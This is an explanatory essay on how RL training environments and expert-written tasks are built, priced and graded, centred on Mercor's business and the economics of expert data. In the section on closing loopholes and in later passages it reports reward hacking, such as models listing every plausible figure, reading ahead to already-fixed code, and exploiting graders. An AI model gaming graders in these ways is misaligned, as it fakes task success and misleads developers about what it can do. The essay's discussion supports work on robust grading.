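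In Sequoia Capital's 2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, describes a legal example. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a project they had worked on. They outlined all the messages, emails and documents in the case file, including the file sizes, and language models helped fill them in. Mercor then loaded everything into a copy of Google's office software. One task was to compare the maximum liability of an oil tanker company with that of an energy company under a petroleum law.

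The grader for such a question is usually a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. It might ask whether the memo gives the right figure, cites the clause that limits liability, and takes account of an email that changed the deal. A language model reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The simplest score is:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

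Expert data is slow to write. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about the people who do this work, describes a Mercor project in which several hundred contractors wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

### Closing the loopholes

The people Barber and Denain interviewed cared most about preventing reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. If a rubric requires only that the correct liability figure appear in a memo, a model can list every plausible figure. In coding tasks, models have looked ahead in a project's history to a version where programmers had already fixed the bug. One founder said making a grader robust takes many rounds of repairs. Reward hacking remained a top concern even though models had become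 less prone to it over the previous year.

Mercor tests a new task by having a model attempt it ten times. Software and human reviewers then check whether the scores match the quality of the answers. The rubric also has to work for unusual answers, because a developer may later train on a hundred attempts at the same task. Even a grader that resists cheating can miss bad design in a program that passes every test.

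Builders also have to set each task's difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2 percent success rate, the chance of at least one success is 73 percent in 64 attempts and 92 percent in 128. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a second expert has to solve it without seeing the answer. Developers want a range of difficulties, because tasks that are too hard at first can become useful later in training. They may drop a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time.

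Hard tasks aren't necessarily useful for training. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026), a review of methods for producing environments, describes a test by SWE-smith, a project that generates coding tasks. In that test, difficulty ratings predicted whether a model could solve a task, but not how much it would learn from training on it.

### What a task costs

Interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, though complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. The replica software costs extra, about $20,000 for a website and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack. Spread over 300 tasks, the Slack replica would add $1,000 to each. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Foody gives a range of $50 to $10,000 per task. In his example, a task takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, which costs Mercor $1,500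 before it adds a margin.

The founders of Mechanize, who call experts' tacit knowledge the bottleneck, defend high prices by comparing them with the cost of computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens:

$$64\times 500{,}000\times\frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000}=\$480$$

Using the task in five training runs costs a developer $2,400 in computing. They argued that spending that much to train on a $100 task would be foolish, and predicted in August 2025 that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Foody's figure of $2,000 for a legal task is close to that, but most of the price range given in the interviews was lower.

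Mechanize sells RL tasks, and its answer depends heavily on the inputs. The figure of 500,000 tokens per attempt was a forecast, and attempts at the most demanding tasks averaged about 100,000 at the time. Erdil and colleagues took the 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but the DeepSeek team reports 16 answers per question for R1-Zero. They used Grok 4's retail price of $15 because a developer could have sold the same computing time to customers.

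| Tokens per attempt | Attempts | Computing for one run | Computing for five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16 | $24 | $120 |
| 100,000 | 64 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | 16 | $120 | $600 |
| 500,000 | 64 | $480 | $2,400 |

Even if five runs cost $2,400 per task, cheap tasks could be the better buy. Suppose half of all $200 tasks are usable, compared with 95 percent of $2,000 tasks. If the developer puts every task through all five runs, each usable task costs $5,200 with the cheap supplier and about $4,600 with the expensive one. If it drops bad tasks after the first run, the costs fall to about $3,300 and $4,500. Expensive tasks are then worth the money only if models learn more from them, or if cheap tasks have faults that a first run doesn't reveal, such as a loophole in the grader that a model can exploit to appear successful.

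### The market for experts

According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

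Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its gross revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report.

Pay for experts varies widely. Mercor's website gave an average contracted rate of $90 an hour in November 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists advertised rates of up to $400 for civil rights lawyers, $170 for some physicists and $120 for software engineers. Those rates are at the high end. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a market summary by the job board AITraining.jobs, gives a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates in early December. Its companion report, *The AI Training Rate Card*, gives medians of $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents. Advertised rates don't show how many hours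 of work people get.

### Indispensable, or just cheap?

Developers may be buying so much expert data because their models can't improve without it, or because it costs so little compared with computing that even a modest benefit would justify the price.

The budgets of the largest developers fit the second explanation. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The first figure is about 5 percent of the second, though this is only a rough guide because the figures come from different companies. If environments cost anything like that share of a developer's computing budget, the developer could buy expert tasks to reduce the risk of wasting the rest.

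For smaller training runs, experts can be the main expense. Foody reports that Mercor trained the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computing, and that the model's score on corporate law tasks rose from 4.7 to 26.6 percent. At the $2,000 per task Foody quotes for legal work, the data would cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing. Mercor sells some datasets to several customers, so each buyer might pay less. Still, a company that pays several times as much for tasks as for computing presumably believes that extra computing can't replace the tasks.

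Mercor wrote both the training tasks and the test, although Foody says the model also improved on other tests of professional work. The larger problem is that, without a comparison, we can't tell how much the lawyers contributed. Someone would have to train another copy of GLM 4.7 on 1,800 legal tasks written by a model, with the same computing budget, and test both copies on tasks from a third source.

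Foody's other figures also warrant some caution. He says certain leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, those tasks would cost $100 million, about as much as Mercor's average monthly revenue from all its customers in the first half of 2026. So most tasks must cost much less, or such orders must be rare.

### A shortage of experts or of managers

Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for people looking for this work, attributes high pay to a "genuine supply constraint". However, one founder told Barber and Denain in an interview that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality are. A researcher at a newer lab said that few people can oversee the work. Supervisors have to keep contractors motivated and check that they are not submitting a language model's answers as their own.

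Mercor's published numbers mostly support the interviewees. In January, Fortune (2026) found an average rate of $86 an hour on the company's website and payments to experts of about $2 million a day. By November, the average rate was $90 and daily payments were more than $4 million. Dividing payments by the hourly rate gives about 23,000 hours of work a day in January and 44,000 in November. Hours nearly doubled while average hourly pay rose by 5 percent, and a serious shortage of experts should have pushed pay up faster.

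A shift towards lower-paid work could have held the average down. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) also gives a higher average for Mercor, $110 in October, but doesn't explain where the figure comes from. If that figure is right, average pay rose by 28 percent, which would make a shortage more plausible.

But many contractors seem to have less work than they want. Foody counts 2.5 million expert hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers. 凤凰网 reports Mercor's estimate that 30,000 people work on its platform each week, which would imply an average of only about six hours each. Mercor claims more than five million experts in its network. One writer in the 凤凰网 article planned to use the pay for a deposit on a flat, but her project stopped after two days and was then cancelled.

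A surplus of lawyers and writers doesn't help a company that needs rare specialists, such as the prompt-injection experts Trajectory Labs struggles to hire. Supervising also takes expertise. According to the interviewees, the best task designers know a field well and have used the latest models enough to recognise where they fail, and few people have had time to learn both.

Companies can probably improve their organisation faster than the world can train more radiologists. Foody writes that Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. The company has told investors it expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying contractors and other direct costs, to rise from 33 percent in mid-2026 to 56 percent in 2030. Unless it is exaggerating to investors, Mercor expects to pay for less expert time per dollar of data it sells, partly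 because it can sell the same dataset more than once.

### Environments that models generate

A language model can also write the task, build the software environment for it and correct the code until it runs. In AgentWorldModel, a project Jiaxin Zhang describes, more than 85 percent of the generated environments worked on the first attempt. The difficult part is ensuring that the tasks have correct answers and are worth learning.

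One good way to generate problems is to break something that works. The generator sets up a web server, confirms that it responds, changes a file permission and asks the model being trained to find the fault. The test that confirmed the server was working then serves as the grader. The generator doesn't have to be able to solve the problem, because it knows what it changed. This weakens Foody's argument that measuring a model's limits requires someone with abilities beyond them.

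The method may be harder to apply to law. A generator could delete a clause from a sound contract and ask another model what is missing. But it would introduce only the kinds of mistake it had learned to recognize, and clients pay good lawyers partly to notice other kinds.

Generated tasks also need filtering. In a 2026 project called Endless Terminals, a leading model attempted each task 16 times, and the researchers discarded any task it never solved. That removed about half of the tasks that had built successfully. The filter can't distinguish a broken task from one that is too hard for the model, so it also removes the problems that could teach the strongest models most. A human expert can show that such a problem is worth keeping by solving it. Experts may be hardest to replace in this role for developers whose own models are the best available.

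Scores on generated tasks can also overstate what models learn from them. In Endless Terminals, models improved greatly on generated problems but only slightly on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks written by people, unless they had first learned the format through supervised fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning often uses a stronger model's successful attempts, so part of the later gain may come from distillation.

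Adding more environments doesn't solve this by itself. In Agent-World, another 2026 project, the average score across four areas roughly doubled as the number of generated environments grew from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off. Scores did keep improving over several rounds when Agent-World identified the model's weakest areas and generated tasks for them. Generated tasks can work well, but a developer needs good tests to know which ones to generate. Most projects check only roughly whether their training tasks resemble the tests, so some of the reported transfer may be due to overlap.

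### Rubrics and judges without experts

Applying a rubric is easier than writing one. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, judged misleading comparisons far better once it had an explicit rubric. It is still unclear whether models can also write the rubrics.

Foody says that a model can't reliably do this for its own mistakes. It might get half of the criteria wrong, which he calls "unworkable" for training. Mercor sells the human alternative, and Foody gives no experiment to support the figure. A rubric that is half wrong may still be useful, depending on the kind of error.

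A rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria, of which only five are correct. If the other five are unrelated to quality and a typical answer meets half of them, an excellent answer scores 7.5 and a terrible one 2.5. The model can still learn from that difference, though more slowly. If the other five reward the opposite of good work, both answers score 5 and the model learns nothing. This is more likely when one model writes both the rubric and the answers, because it will probably make the same mistakes in both.

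A judge can also be good enough at first and then hold the model back. Suppose that the true quality of a model's answers varies with standard deviation σ, and the judge's errors have standard deviation τ. If both follow bell curves and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score, the expected gain in true quality is proportional to:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

If τ stays at 1 while training makes the answers more alike, so that σ falls from 2 to 0.5, the gain shrinks by a factor of eight, compared with four for a perfect judge. Early in training, the judge only has to tell a sensible memo from a confused one, but later it has to choose between two competent memos that differ on one subtle point. It may not be able to assess that point any more accurately than the model that wrote them.

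A judge may also consistently reward the wrong thing. According to Jiaxin Zhang, the R2E-Gym project trained models to grade coding attempts without running the code, and found that the models responded to the style of the reasoning instead of the quality of the fix. In ARE, a set of simulated environments, models learned to exploit the grader, which then had to be repaired.

Foody accepts some exceptions. A strong model can write tasks and rubrics for a weaker one, which helps developers who are catching up but not those in the lead. In cybersecurity, one agent can attack a simulated system while another defends it, so the result of the attack replaces the rubric. People then mostly have to make the simulation realistic.

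### Learning from real use

Customers create tasks whenever they use a model, and they often show whether they liked the result. Barber and Denain mention Cursor, a coding-tool company that can build training tasks from its users' data. If a programmer keeps a suggested change and the program still works a week later, the model's developer has a reward close to the grounded rewards Silver and Sutton want, without anyone having to write a rubric.

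Training on users' approval should work best where users can quickly see whether an answer is good. A client may approve a contract whose flaw appears only in a lawsuit five years later. Training on that approval would teach the model to write contracts that look good. A paid lawyer might have found the flaw in an hour.

Mercor also offers to help businesses earn money from records of their employees' work, after software has masked more than 60 kinds of identifying detail. Such records could show how an analyst builds a spreadsheet without a staged demonstration, but they still contain human expertise that the business has already paid for. Access may also be difficult, because although some software companies work with AI developers, Barber and Denain note that Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

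### How little of the economy has a public test

Developers need to be able to test two kinds of work to know whether training on one helps with the other. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public or partly public benchmarks with the US government's list of occupations and their tasks. Mercor used a language model to match benchmark problems to tasks, and counted a task as covered if at least five problems matched it. By that measure, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5 percent.

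Of 923 occupations, 208 have at least one covered task. Even that overstates the coverage, because those occupations have only about four covered tasks each on average, while a typical occupation has about 20 tasks. Coverage is also very uneven:

| Job family | Occupations with a covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 |
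| Science | 15 of 60 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

The benchmarks test lawyers' work fairly often but barely cover the work of legal secretaries and court clerks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

Mercor calls the results provisional, and it sells evaluations, so large gaps are good for its business. The count is lower because the list leaves out tests that leading models have already mastered, limits the number of benchmarks in each job family, and includes only tests in which the model carries out a task instead of answering questions about it. Developers also have private environments that no public map can include, so 5 percent is not an estimate of what they can train on.

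A model's scores can differ greatly even between two kinds of desk work. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Mercor's published rankings in accounting, with 71.5 percent, and in law, with 27.4 percent on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks written by lawyers. The two tests use different standards, so the gap doesn't measure how much better the model is at accounting. But the legal score shows that lawyers can still write tasks that a leading model usually fails. For most other occupations, outsiders have no comparable test.
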